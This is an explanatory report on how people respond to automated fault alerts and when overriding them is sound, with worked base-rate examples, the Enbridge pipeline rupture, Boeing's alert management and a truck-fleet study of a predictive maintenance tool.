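### Why a good detector of rare faults raises mostly false alarms

In the pump example, the aid assessed each pump once, and about a quarter of its alerts were correct. Continuous monitoring makes the share of correct alerts much smaller, because the aid has many more chances to raise a false alert.

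Suppose that leak-detection software checks an oil pipeline every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. It catches 95% of leaks, its false alarm rate is 0.1%, and the pipeline leaks once every five years on average. (All these numbers are invented.) Then

correct alarms per year = 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19

false alarms per year ≈ 52,560 × 0.001 ≈ 53

Only about one alarm in 280 is correct. An operator who is on duty a quarter of the time gets 13 false alarms a year and a real one about every 21 years. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 277,000 checks. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but the software will then miss more leaks or find them later.

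In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster, because starting a pump or closing a valve can disturb the measurements for a while. Operators therefore learn, correctly, that alarms are usually false and when to expect false ones. An operator who assumes that every alarm on this pipeline is false will be right more than 99% of the time, and will see no evidence against that assumption in their daily work until the pipeline leaks.

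### Checking, ignoring and the cry-wolf effect

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled earlier experiments on how people respond to alarms. As the share of correct alarms fell, people acted on fewer alarms without checking and checked more of them first. Checking takes time, so false alarms slow down even people who never ignore an alarm.

Whether people stop responding to alarms altogether seems to depend on whether they can check them. Schuler describes four experiments that Dietrich Manzey and colleagues published in 2014, in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were correct, depending on the group. In the first experiment, participants couldn't verify an alarm, and those who received mostly false ones left many unanswered, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In the second, participants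 could look up whether an alarm was real, and they ignored far fewer. The improvement persisted in the third, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, a heavier second task made people ignore alarms again.

These results suggest that a technician who can put a vibration meter on the pump is less likely to ignore a correct warning than an operator who has no independent measurement and three other problems to deal with. But Schuler also notes that experimenters make hazards much more common than they are in real life. Even in the group with the smallest share of correct alarms, one in ten was correct, so the results don't show what people do when only one in 280 is.

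Reducing false alarms isn't always an improvement if it means more misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots watch for traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task. The pilots did better on both tasks with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made the two errors equally often. But in a flight simulation that Stephen Dixon and colleagues published the same year, people whose aid gave many false alarms did worse on their tracking task than people without an aid. Perhaps the pilots found even the false alerts informative, since two aircraft that pass fairly close deserve a look anyway, whereas a false leak alarm is less useful to an operator.

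### Distrust, overload and algorithm aversion

An entry such as "alarm acknowledged, no action taken" can have at least three causes, and they call for different remedies.

Distrust learned from false alarms should depend on the particular alarm's record. A crew may ignore the vibration alert on pump 14 and still respond promptly to a fire alarm. The remedy is to improve the alert or give people a quick way to check it, but the crew may take a while to notice the improvement. Schuler describes a 2022 experiment in which participants classified underwater vessels with an aid whose reliability changed between 55% and 95%. They reduced their use of the aid more when it got worse than they increased it when it got better.

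Alarm overload can make people miss correct warnings even when they trust every alarm. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Nobody can investigate an alarm every two or three seconds, even if all of them are correct. In a log, overload should show up as clusters of unanswered alarms at busy times, including kinds that the same people normally act on. Better accuracy helps only if it reduces the number of alarms. Grouping alarms from the same disturbance, or suppressing the less important ones, addresses the problem more directly.

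Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it does better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. Their participants lost confidence in an algorithm's forecasts faster than in a human's after the same mistake, and many preferred the human even when they had seen the algorithm do better. In a plant, the sign would be a sudden drop in use after one conspicuous error, larger than the aid's record justifies and extending to suggestions unrelated to the error.

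This evidence comes from forecasting tasks, not from industrial staff. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a laboratory study, found a similar effect that did not depend on a conspicuous error. Participants had a fairly accurate aid that showed a confidence level with its advice, but they used that advice about as badly as the least efficient strategies modelled in the study. Pairs of people combined their judgements much better than participants combined theirs with the aid's. Participants may have been averse to the aid, or they may have overrated their own ability to detect the signal. A plant could test which explanation applies by presenting the same suggestion sometimes as a colleague's and sometimes as the software's.

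One visible error doesn't always lead to aversion to the aid. The AutoCAMS students who saw an early wrong diagnosis responded by checking more thoroughly, but they had readings that could show within seconds whether a diagnosis was right. Without such readings, the only way to act on reduced trust is to ignore the aid more often.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. They defined reliability as the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly gives no warning. They collected comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one, scored each by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed, and fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor harmed, at 70% reliability.

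In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped studies that lacked a proper baseline, added three others, and measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance.

| | Wickens and Dixon | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 35 | 34 |
| Break-even reliability | 70% | 65% |
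| 95% confidence interval | 63% to 77% | 39% to 72% |
| Variation that reliability explains | 41% | 24% |

The line that Rein and colleagues fitted is

d = 7.11 × r − 4.64

where r is the aid's reliability and d is its benefit in standard deviations. Setting d to zero gives the 65%. The two estimates look like independent confirmation, but they share many of the same studies.

All nine negative effects in Rein and colleagues' data come from two simulated-flight studies by the same research group. Without those two studies, there would be no break-even point to estimate, because no aid in the other ten worsened performance on average. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the two more reliable aids improved detection, which provides some separate support for a threshold in this region.

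The bigger problem for industry is that cases where an aid correctly raises no alert count towards its reliability. The aid in the pump example is right about 949 of 1,000 pumps, so it is 95% reliable even though 73% of its alerts are false. The pipeline software is 99.9% reliable. Both pass the 70% test, as would a broken detector that never raised an alarm.

Rein and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they applied their threshold to software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software's reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted all the pairs of aircraft for which it had correctly given no warning, and below the interval when they left these pairs out. They asked for air traffic controllers' help in deciding which of these pairs should count.

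The share of alerts that were correct did not predict how much an aid helped across the studies compared. In one study, students searching images did much better with an aid than without it, even though only 23% of its alerts were correct. In Dixon's flight simulation, 56% of one aid's alerts were correct, and people did much worse with it. This may be because the students had nothing else to do, while the people in the simulator were also flying an aircraft, but the tasks differed in many other ways too.

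Both syntheses included only experiments in which people could see all the data that the aid used. When a sensor picks up something that a technician can't see or hear, the alternative to an unreliable aid may be no warning. An aid that is well under 70% reliable could then still be useful, so neither synthesis provides a minimum reliability that a plant could write into a contract.

### Alerts in aircraft maintenance

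Airlines face the same trade-off with alerts that predict which part of an aircraft will fail. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* describes maintenance companies adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Boeing says it has worked with customers to reduce clutter by changing the alerts' logic and frequency and by tailoring them to each customer's preferences.

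In 2025, three Boeing engineers described how to manage a catalogue of thousands of alerts. Sindewald, Latini and Rice, in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, recommend setting a minimum performance for each alert according to costs, before anyone develops it. They give no formula, but in the simplest version, acting on an alert pays if

share of alerts that are correct > cost of an inspection / cost that a correct alert avoids

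If an inspection costs $1,000 and a timely repair avoids a $40,000 disruption, an alert is worth acting on when more than 2.5% of such alerts are correct. Near that threshold, mechanics would find nothing wrong in about 39 out of 40 inspections, and they could stop taking the alert seriously even though acting on it would still save the airline money. The threshold includes the cost of inspecting after a false alert but not the false alert's effect on how mechanics respond to the next one.

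After testing a new alert on live data, the engineers run it for a "burn-in" period and compare how often it appears with how often they expected it to. They then track how often airlines act on it. If airlines often reject an alert or let it expire, the engineers investigate it in detail, including what share of its warnings are correct and what share of failures it catches. Alerts that can't be repaired should be removed, because keeping them leads to "operator fatigue and distrust".

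This is a practical way to find bad alerts, since the airlines' responses are much easier to collect than data on the condition of every part. But a rejection can also reflect an overloaded maintenance team, or mechanics who have stopped trusting any alerts. Sindewald and colleagues warn that missing data and shortages of spare parts can make an alert look worse than it is. The detailed investigation is therefore essential to keep Boeing from withdrawing a good alert because an airline ignored it.

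An alert can also become less reliable without any change to its software. Boeing developed one for a 737 MAX valve that helps cool hot air from the engines. The valve usually failed because a seal tore, and the alert detected when a tear began. The supplier then modified the valve so that the seal rarely tears, which means a larger share of any alerts on modified valves will be false. Boeing is suppressing the alert for airlines that report having made the modification, a process that has already taken many years.

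Airlines can measure some of the cost of false alerts by counting "no fault found" cases, in which a workshop finds nothing wrong with a part it receives. Lufthansa Technik, a maintenance company, says that its software for engine bleed-air systems reduced such cases significantly. In Aviation Week's *Predictive Maintenance’s Promise, Part 1*, it also credits the software with halving the number of grounded aircraft among its A320 customers. These claims come from the company that sells the software, and neither it nor Boeing gives the share of alerts that were false.

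### The Enbridge pipeline rupture

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke open near Marshall, Michigan. The control room in Edmonton received leak alarms within minutes, but the staff did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours and restarted the pipeline twice in the meantime. About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, 81% of it during the restarts. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, supports reading this as a case of under-reliance, although some writers cite it as automation bias.

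Enbridge's leak-detection software calculated how much oil should be flowing through each pipeline section and compared this with the flow meter readings. If the difference was too large, it raised an alarm that showed the size of the imbalance but not its cause. A leak-detection analyst then interpreted the alarm.

The analysts blamed "column separation", a bubble of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipeline is too low. It is common and fairly harmless, and it makes the software's calculations unreliable. But oil that escapes through a hole also leaves a void, so a rupture can look like column separation on the screen.

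| Time | What the control room's data showed | How staff explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 pm | Pressure alarms and an automatic shutdown at the Marshall pumping station | The planned shutdown that was under way |
| By 6:03 pm | A leak alarm of the most severe type | Column separation |
| 4:04 to 5:03 am, first restart | Repeated leak alarms and almost no pressure beyond Marshall | Column separation, with oil drained away during the shutdown |
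| 7:20 to 7:52 am, second restart | Many more leak alarms, still almost no pressure | Column separation |
| 10:16 am | A large pressure drop in the records from the previous evening | A computer or instrument problem |

The staff had good evidence against their explanation. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes elevation, but the land around Marshall is fairly flat. During the first restart, the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the pipeline, but after almost an hour only 71,000 had arrived at the other end. He told a colleague that either the line had drained or "else I'm leaking. One of the two". Under Enbridge's procedures, a difference of more than 10% between these volumes counted as a confirmed leak.

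The staff rejected a correct alarm, which is under-reliance rather than automation bias. One episode fits automation bias better. The first leak alarm cleared by itself when the oil stopped flowing, as such alarms always did after a shutdown. Two operators took this as a sign that all was well, and told investigators that they then stopped worrying about the low pressure.

Of the three causes of under-reliance, learned distrust fits best. According to the NTSB, real ruptures were so rare, and leak alarms during startups and shutdowns so frequent, that staff naturally assumed the cause was column separation. The pipeline-safety expert Richard Kuprewicz told Inside Climate News that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false (*Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*). Overload does not explain a 17-hour mistake well, since analysts received an average of only 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms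 per shift. The staff distrusted this software in one condition, in which it really was unreliable, and did not dislike algorithms in general.

But the staff responded to the alarms, unlike in the simplest form of the cry-wolf effect. They called the analyst, discussed the problem with a supervisor and estimated how long the line would take to fill. Their distrust affected the explanation they chose, and the analyst's authority then discouraged others from questioning it. The operator at the receiving terminal said that he had suggested a leak and that the analyst had dismissed the idea. Later, a regional manager took the lack of phone calls from the public as evidence against a rupture, although residents had been reporting the smell to the emergency services since the previous evening.

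A confusion of terms made this worse. The analysts were instructed to tell the shift lead that the software was unreliable during column separation, which made an alarm weak evidence either way, and to leave the restart decision to the operator. But when the shift lead asked whether the alarm was valid, the analyst called it "false", which in the control room meant that the pipeline could restart without special approval.

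Enbridge already had a rule that required operators to shut down a pipeline if they couldn't resolve an abnormal condition within ten minutes, whether or not they believed the alarm. The company introduced it after an earlier rupture, in 1991, when staff blamed column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for more than an hour. By 2010, staff had become used to exceeding the limit, and during the first restart a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed more time.

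Operators trained for leaks on a simulator every year, but the simulator had no leak-detection alarms, so they learned to recognise a leak from the pressure readings alone. They encountered the alarm only at work, where it had almost always been false.

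## Expert override: when ignoring an alert is sound

Unlike the Enbridge staff, technicians often have good reasons for dismissing an alert. A technician may agree that a part is wearing out and still leave it alone, because replacing it today would cost more than the risk justifies. Judging such an override requires knowing how likely a breakdown was and what the repair would have cost, and maintenance logs seldom record either.

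### When a repair pays

Let p be the probability that a machine breaks down unless someone repairs it, B the breakdown cost that the repair would avoid, and c the cost of the repair. A repair pays if

p × B > c, or equivalently p > c / B

If replacing the bearing in the cooling-water pump costs $2,000 and a breakdown would cost $20,000, replacement is worthwhile only when the risk of a breakdown is above 10%. A technician who puts the risk at 6% should leave the bearing in, even if it is damaged, as the alert indicates. If the only available crew would have to abandon a more urgent job, the repair might effectively cost $5,000, which raises the threshold to 25%. If a standby pump can take over, a breakdown might cost only $4,000, and at the original repair cost the threshold is 50%. The vibration signal contains none of this information, so two technicians can be right to respond differently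 to the same alert.

The probability covers only the time until the next chance to decide. A technician who waits a week can still replace the bearing then, so the main risk of waiting is a breakdown during that week. But a repair today makes a repair next month less likely, which is a reason to do it now.

The Boeing engineers apply similar reasoning to a whole category of alerts when they advise setting an alert's minimum performance according to costs. A technician applies it to one machine, whose risk and repair cost may both be far from average.

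The rule can favour acting on an alarm even when it is probably false. In the invented pipeline example, only one leak alarm in 280 was correct. If a shutdown costs $100,000 and prompt action on a real leak avoids more than $28 million in damage, the operator should still shut the pipeline down for every alarm they can't rule out by other means.

Harris and Yellen (2024) show in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* that technicians would need discretion even if an aid made the best possible use of its data. For example, an aid might raise an alert exactly when the risk of a breakdown exceeds 10%.

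| | Repair pays above a 5% risk | Repair pays above a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert (risk above 10%)** | Repair | Depends on whether the risk exceeds 20% |
| **No alert (risk below 10%)** | Depends on whether the risk exceeds 5% | Leave the machine running |

When the alert alone isn't enough to decide, the technician has to go back to the underlying readings. An aid that displayed its risk estimate as well as an alert would help in both uncertain cases, but the technician would still have to supply the costs.

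Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better decisions, because an error matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold for acting. *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics* (Xie, Abdin and Fang, 2025) compared two ways of planning maintenance for turbofan engines. One predicts failures as accurately as possible, then chooses the cheapest plan. The other tunes the prediction model to reduce the cost of the resulting decisions. The second reduced regret, the extra cost compared with the best possible decision, by up to 22%.

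### A fleet of 700 trucks

Harris and Yellen studied a US company that makes consumer goods and delivers them in its own trucks. Several hundred technicians decide when to repair the engines, and each typically looks after 30 to 60 trucks. In March 2020 the company bought a tool that warns of likely engine breakdowns, which Harris and Yellen call PredictFix to keep the company anonymous.

A truck in this fleet produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and 10 fault codes a day. Technicians told the researchers that a very large share of the codes are false alarms, and nobody could follow them all. PredictFix condenses the same measurements and codes into alerts for particular problems, such as a high risk of overheating or a coolant leak, so it gives technicians no information they didn't already have. The company's managers decided which kinds of alert to label high-severity and which to label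 medium-severity.

The researchers obtained sensor data, fault codes, alerts and maintenance records for about 700 heavy-duty trucks. They compared the six months before the company introduced the tool with a twenty-month period starting in March 2021, a year after the introduction. Each observation covers one truck for one week (a truck-week), and there were 4,406 truck-weeks in the first period and 16,925 in the second. They excluded scheduled maintenance, so a "repair" in this study is one a technician chose to do.

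High-severity alerts preceded 21.4% of the breakdowns (the tool's hit rate) and occurred in 2.3% of the weeks without a breakdown (its false alarm rate). Harris and Yellen also trained their own machine-learning model on all the truck data, and at the same false alarm rate it caught only slightly more breakdowns. The gap between the model and the medium-severity alerts was much larger.

Technicians might have repaired the same trucks without the alerts, so the researchers had to account for this when measuring the response. They trained a second model to reproduce the tool's alerts and applied it to data from before technicians received them, to find the weeks in which the tool would have raised one. In those weeks, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair the truck than in the week before. Once technicians received the alerts, the increase was 26.3 points. The difference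 of 18 points is the estimated effect of a high-severity alert, which is large given that technicians did a repair in 10.5% of all truck-weeks. For medium-severity alerts, the estimated effect was about 5 points.

Even so, technicians repaired the truck in the same week after only 36.6% of high-severity alerts. In the other cases, they may have weighed the costs and decided against a repair. They may also have overlooked alerts, misunderstood them, or stopped taking them seriously after too many false ones.

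### How often a breakdown follows an alert

Engines broke down in about 1.5% of truck-weeks. Together with the hit rate and the false alarm rate, this gives the share of high-severity alerts that came with a breakdown:

0.214 × 0.015 / (0.214 × 0.015 + 0.023 × 0.985) ≈ 12%

About seven out of eight alerts came without a breakdown in the same week. In weeks with no high-severity alert, the calculated breakdown rate is 1.2%. A breakdown is thus roughly ten times as likely in a week with an alert, but still unlikely.

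The 12% understates how risky these trucks were when the alert appeared, because technicians repaired some of them and probably prevented breakdowns. If a repair always prevents a breakdown in that week, all the breakdowns came from the 63.4% of alerts that led to no repair, and the risk for those trucks was 12% / 0.634, or about 20%. If technicians chose the riskiest trucks for repair, the average risk across all alerts was higher still.

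The researchers matched alerts with breakdowns by week, which distorts the figures in the opposite direction. An alert that appeared an hour before the engine failed counts as a success, although nobody could have acted on it. The share of alerts that gave a technician time to prevent a breakdown could therefore be lower than these figures suggest.

### Separating beliefs from costs

A repair record can't show why a technician left a truck alone, since a low estimate of the risk and a high repair cost lead to the same decision. Harris and Yellen separate the two with a statistical model based on the decision rule. In its simplest form, the probability that a technician repairs a truck in a given week is

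P(repair) = Λ(θ × (ρ − g))

where ρ is the technician's own estimate of the breakdown risk and g is the expected repair cost as a fraction of the breakdown cost. The logistic function, Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number into a probability. When ρ equals g, the technician is as likely to repair the truck as not. The number θ is large if technicians stick closely to the rule, and small if costs that the researchers can't observe, such as a missing part, often change the decision.

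The method depends on facts that affect only one side of the comparison. A long queue of open jobs makes another repair more costly for the workshop but reveals nothing about any particular engine. If technicians do fewer repairs when the queue is long, the size of the drop shows how they respond to cost. An abnormal reading does reveal something about the engine, so if technicians do more repairs after seeing one, the increase shows how much risk they infer from it. (A reading can also point to a more expensive repair, and Harris and Yellen estimate that effect separately from the company's accounts.)

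These comparisons give only relative sizes. To convert them into probabilities, the researchers also assume that technicians' estimates are correct on average and that technicians see no risk in the safest trucks. The full model then adds the future benefit of a repair, assuming the repair resets the engine's condition.

The study's most important assumption is that technicians know nothing about a truck's breakdown risk beyond what is in the data. This is more plausible for a truck with hundreds of sensors than for most industrial machines, but a technician can still hear a rattle or talk to the driver. If a technician skipped a repair because the engine sounded fine on a test drive, the model would probably attribute the decision to an unusually high repair cost. The model can therefore be used to identify sound overrides when the repair was expensive or the technician interpreted the data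 better than the alert system, but not when the technician knew something about the engine that the sensors had missed, which is what people usually mean by expert judgement.

### Better estimates and fewer needless repairs

Harris and Yellen estimated technicians' beliefs separately for the periods with and without the tool and compared them with actual breakdowns. The AUC of these beliefs was 0.598 without the tool, not far above guessing, and 0.704 with it. The researchers' own machine-learning model reached 0.779, so the tool closed 59% of the gap between the technicians and the model.

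This is a fairly demanding test, because the researchers inferred technicians' beliefs from repairs, and the only breakdown data they used was the overall frequency. Before the tool was introduced, technicians' estimates were mainly inconsistent, differing widely between trucks with the same actual risk. This inconsistency largely disappeared afterwards.

To express the improvement in money, the researchers simulated 500,000 truck-years of decisions at pre-pandemic repair costs. They ran the simulation separately with technicians' beliefs from before the tool, their beliefs from after it, and the benchmark's risk estimates.

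| | Without the tool | With the tool | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for breakdowns | 0.598 | 0.704 | 0.779 |
| Truck-weeks with a wrong decision (simulated) | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% by definition |
| Yearly cost per truck above the benchmark (simulated) | $283 | $43 | $0 |

In Harris and Yellen's calculation, the tool saved $240 to $480 per truck per year, or about 85% of what better decisions could have saved. The lower figure assumes that a breakdown costs $5,000 and the upper one $10,000, which doubles all the amounts, so the range isn't a margin of error. The calculation doesn't subtract the price of the tool.

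The company bought PredictFix to identify trucks that were about to break down, but the whole saving came from repairs that technicians no longer did. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. At $5,000 per breakdown, that increase equals one extra breakdown a year for every 80 or so trucks. Before they had the tool, technicians overestimated the risk of a breakdown by ten percentage points or more in 2.2% of truck-weeks, and did expensive repairs as a result. The tool almost eliminated these mistakes.

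Harris and Yellen suggest that the absence of an alert reassured technicians. It shouldn't reassure them much about an average truck, since it lowers the weekly risk only from 1.5% to 1.2%. It is probably most useful for trucks that look worse than they are, such as one that has just produced a burst of fault codes. Harris and Yellen also mention that a technician may feel safer skipping a repair if the lack of an alert would protect them from blame.

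Taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong also risks omission errors, since nearly four out of five breakdowns in this fleet had no high-severity alert before them. The habit was worthwhile here because the avoided repairs saved about five times as much as the extra breakdowns cost. The same change in behaviour might not be worthwhile in a plant where a breakdown could injure someone.

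### Were technicians right to ignore most alerts?

The study shows that technicians with the tool made good decisions overall, but it doesn't separately assess the alerts they ignored. Its figures allow a rough estimate of how many of those alerts they were right to ignore.

While the tool was in use, a repair was worth its cost on average when the risk of a breakdown exceeded 11.5%. This threshold varied widely between cases, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If every truck with a high-severity alert had a 12% risk of a breakdown, a repair would have been worth its cost after slightly more than half of the alerts. At a 20% risk, it would have been worth its cost after about four-fifths of them. Technicians did a repair in the same week after 37% of these alerts, so they may have ignored too many.

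But the risk surely differed between trucks. If most alerts concerned trucks with a 3% risk and a few concerned trucks with a 50% risk, a repair rate of 37% could be about right, provided that technicians could tell the two kinds apart. They had the underlying readings to help them. They may also have repaired some of the other trucks a week or two later, after finishing more urgent jobs.

The low rate of wrong decisions doesn't show that ignoring the alerts was sound. High-severity alerts appeared in about 2.6% of truck-weeks, so ignored ones account for about 1.6% of all truck-weeks. Wrong decisions occurred in 1.5% of truck-weeks in the simulation, so most decisions to ignore an alert could in principle have been wrong.

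The thresholds also come from technicians' behaviour. If a technician fails to notice an alert, the model may attribute the missing repair to a high cost that the researchers couldn't observe, which makes an oversight look like a sound override. The estimated variation in these unobserved costs was 42% larger in the period with the tool. Harris and Yellen plausibly attribute this to pandemic disruption such as parts shortages, but missed alerts might have a similar effect.

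### How robust is the saving?

The raw figures show no improvement. Technicians did repairs in 10.8% of truck-weeks before the tool and 10.5% with it, while breakdowns rose from 1.4% to 1.7%. Neither change is statistically significant. Someone looking only at these totals would conclude that the tool had achieved nothing or done slight harm.

However, these totals aren't precise enough to refute the estimated saving. Before the pandemic, an average repair cost about $600 in labour and materials. If the avoided repairs had been typical, a saving of $300 a year would mean half a repair fewer per truck, which would lower the weekly repair rate by about one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for the change in that rate runs from a fall of about 1.2 points to a rise of about 0.7, so it includes a fall of this size.

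The pandemic is a more serious difficulty, because the company introduced the tool in the month when COVID-19 began to disrupt American business, and the researchers had no comparable fleet without the tool. By the second period, labour and materials for a repair cost $128 more, about a fifth, and workshops had 12% more open jobs per truck. Higher costs should make technicians do fewer repairs and accept more breakdowns, which could hide a benefit from the tool. The model adjusts for such costs, but not for other reasons why technicians might have become better at judging risk, such as having had at least another year of practice at reading the truck data.

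The earlier period also supplied only about a fifth of the truck-weeks, so the estimate of technicians' beliefs without the tool is probably less precise. An imprecise estimate ranks trucks less accurately than the technicians themselves did. Part of the rise in AUC from 0.598 to 0.704 could therefore come from the larger sample in the second period.

An earlier version of the study found a similar result using a different statistical method. Harris's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization*, reported on the same research with Yellen but estimated technicians' beliefs with a neural network. In that version the tool closed 79% of the gap between actual and optimal costs, compared with 85% in the 2024 paper, and again all of the gain came from lower repair costs. But both versions compare the same company before and after the same month, so their agreement can't rule out another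 cause.

The $240 saving would also be hard to find in the company's accounts, because the simulated repair costs include unobserved costs, such as inconvenience and missing parts, whose values are inferred from technicians' behaviour. If technicians' priorities differ from their employer's, perhaps because they want to avoid blame, part of the saving benefits them rather than the company. The conclusion that technicians ranked trucks better with the tool is more secure than the dollar figure because it depends on fewer assumptions.

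A company could get a much firmer answer by introducing such a tool at some workshops before others, in random order. Workshops still waiting for it would face the same shortages and economy as those that already had it.

### Overrides in spare parts and warehouses

Few maintenance studies measure whether overrides were right. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports that five maintenance engineers accepted 82% of a language model's recommendations over 20 incidents, but not whether they were right to reject the others. The 82% isn't comparable with the rate at which the truck technicians acted on alerts, which was less than half as high. The model's published example recommends an immediate inspection, which usually costs much less than an engine repair, so the threshold for accepting it is lower.

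Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured the effects of overrides in a different setting, a retailer of car spare parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. On average, the overrides significantly reduced profits. The merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature and declining products.

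A likely explanation is that past sales are a poor guide to demand for a growing product, so the merchants' knowledge of the market added something. For an old product, the sales history already contains most of the useful information. If the same holds in maintenance, technicians' overrides should be most valuable on new equipment, or just after a modification such as the redesigned 737 MAX valve, when the aid's data no longer match the machine. This extrapolates from merchants to technicians, and nobody seems to have tested it.

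Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers get instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack in which box and in what order. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and a better solution. In other cases they couldn't or wouldn't follow a complicated packing plan exactly. According to Imdahl's slides on the study, about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer. Some of that extra time may be because the packages were awkward and would have been slow to pack in any box.

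Sun and colleagues built an algorithm that predicts when a packer is likely to switch to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance, instead of trying to make packers follow the original ones. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The overrides were costly, but they also showed where the instructions were impractical. A maintenance planner who keeps rejecting a job estimated at two hours because it takes five provides similar information, and the plant would do better to correct the estimate than to discipline the planner.

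People can also override recommendations for their own benefit. Amazon has been testing software that recommends how to distribute staff within its warehouses. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, says that some managers ignored the recommendations and asked engineers to turn the automation off. Managers complained that the software recommended staff cuts after a brief drop in packages, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*. But Amazon's internal documents describe warehouses that kept too many staff and altered time records to hide staff hours. Amazon disputes the report's premise and says it is running a small pilot in which managers still make the final decisions.

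According to one of those documents, Amazon can't properly measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers have to follow it. This is partly true, since nobody sees what a rejected recommendation would have achieved. But if managers always had to comply, nobody could tell whether their overrides would have done better. Allowing overrides in a random half of cases and comparing the results would measure both the algorithm's accuracy and the effect of overrides.

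### Whose overrides are good?

Average results can hide large differences between people, and the best evidence of this comes from outside industry. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use algorithmic risk assessments, reports that judges often override the algorithm but only some outperform it. In a study of 62 judges, the less successful ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of pretrial misconduct. The more successful judges seem to have been better at identifying relevant information. Harris and Yellen don't compare individual technicians, so a few very good or very bad ones could account for much of their result.

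People can also recognise some of an algorithm's errors without being told about them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline where a glitch had caused the software to display incorrect risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow its recommendations in those cases. The result comes from real decisions rather than a laboratory experiment, but it covers only one service and one kind of error.

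To check whether its technicians override alerts soundly, a plant could inspect a random sample of the machines whose alerts they dismissed. It would also need to record each technician's estimate of the risk and reason for waiting when they dismiss the alert, before anyone knows the outcome. The reason matters even more when engineers' corrections help retrain the model, as in *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026), because an override made only on grounds of cost shouldn't count as a correction.

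## Seeing the model's diagnosis before or after one's own analysis

Recording a diagnosis before seeing the aid's might help people like the AutoCAMS students who opened readings that contradicted the aid and failed to take them in. But people who have committed to an answer may be slow to give it up when the aid has a better one.

### Four workflows

Suppose the aid has diagnosed outer-ring damage in the bearing of the cooling-water pump. The plant could present this diagnosis to the technician in four ways.

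| Workflow | When the technician sees the aid's diagnosis | Does the technician record a diagnosis beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion-first | Immediately, with the alarm | No |
| Human-first with revision | After entering their own diagnosis, which they can then change | Yes |
| Suggestion on request | When they ask for it | Only if the software demands it |
| Critic | After entering their own diagnosis, and only if the aid's differs | Yes |

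Seeing the model's diagnosis first saves technicians the most time when it is right, but it exposes them to anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer they see. The usual explanation, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is that people start from the anchor, adjust as they consider the evidence, and tend to stop too early because they settle on the first answer that seems plausible.

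When technicians diagnose a fault before seeing the aid's suggestion, the suggestion can't influence their initial diagnosis. But they may anchor on their own answer, and they have to consider every case twice. Another option is to show the suggestion only on request, so that technicians decide whether and when to see it. Technicians who always ask immediately are in effect seeing the suggestion first, and the aid goes unused if nobody asks.

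With a critic, technicians don't have to review the aid's diagnosis when it matches their own. In principle, they get the same information as with human-first, because no comment means the diagnoses match. In practice, they may take the lack of a comment as stronger confirmation than it is, particularly if the software also gives no comment when it has no data.

The order also affects how strongly agreement between technician and aid supports a diagnosis. Suppose a machine can have only one of two faults, equally common. The aid is right in 90% of cases, the technician alone in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They are then both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%, so when they agree, the diagnosis is correct 97% of the time. In the other 26% of cases they disagree, and the aid is right only 69% of the time, which is a good reason to run a test. If the technician copies the aid,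 they always agree, and the diagnosis is correct 90% of the time, the same as with the aid alone.

Having technicians make their own diagnosis before they see the model's makes the two judgements more independent, but not completely. If both are based on data from the same faulty accelerometer, they may both be wrong in the same way, whichever comes first.

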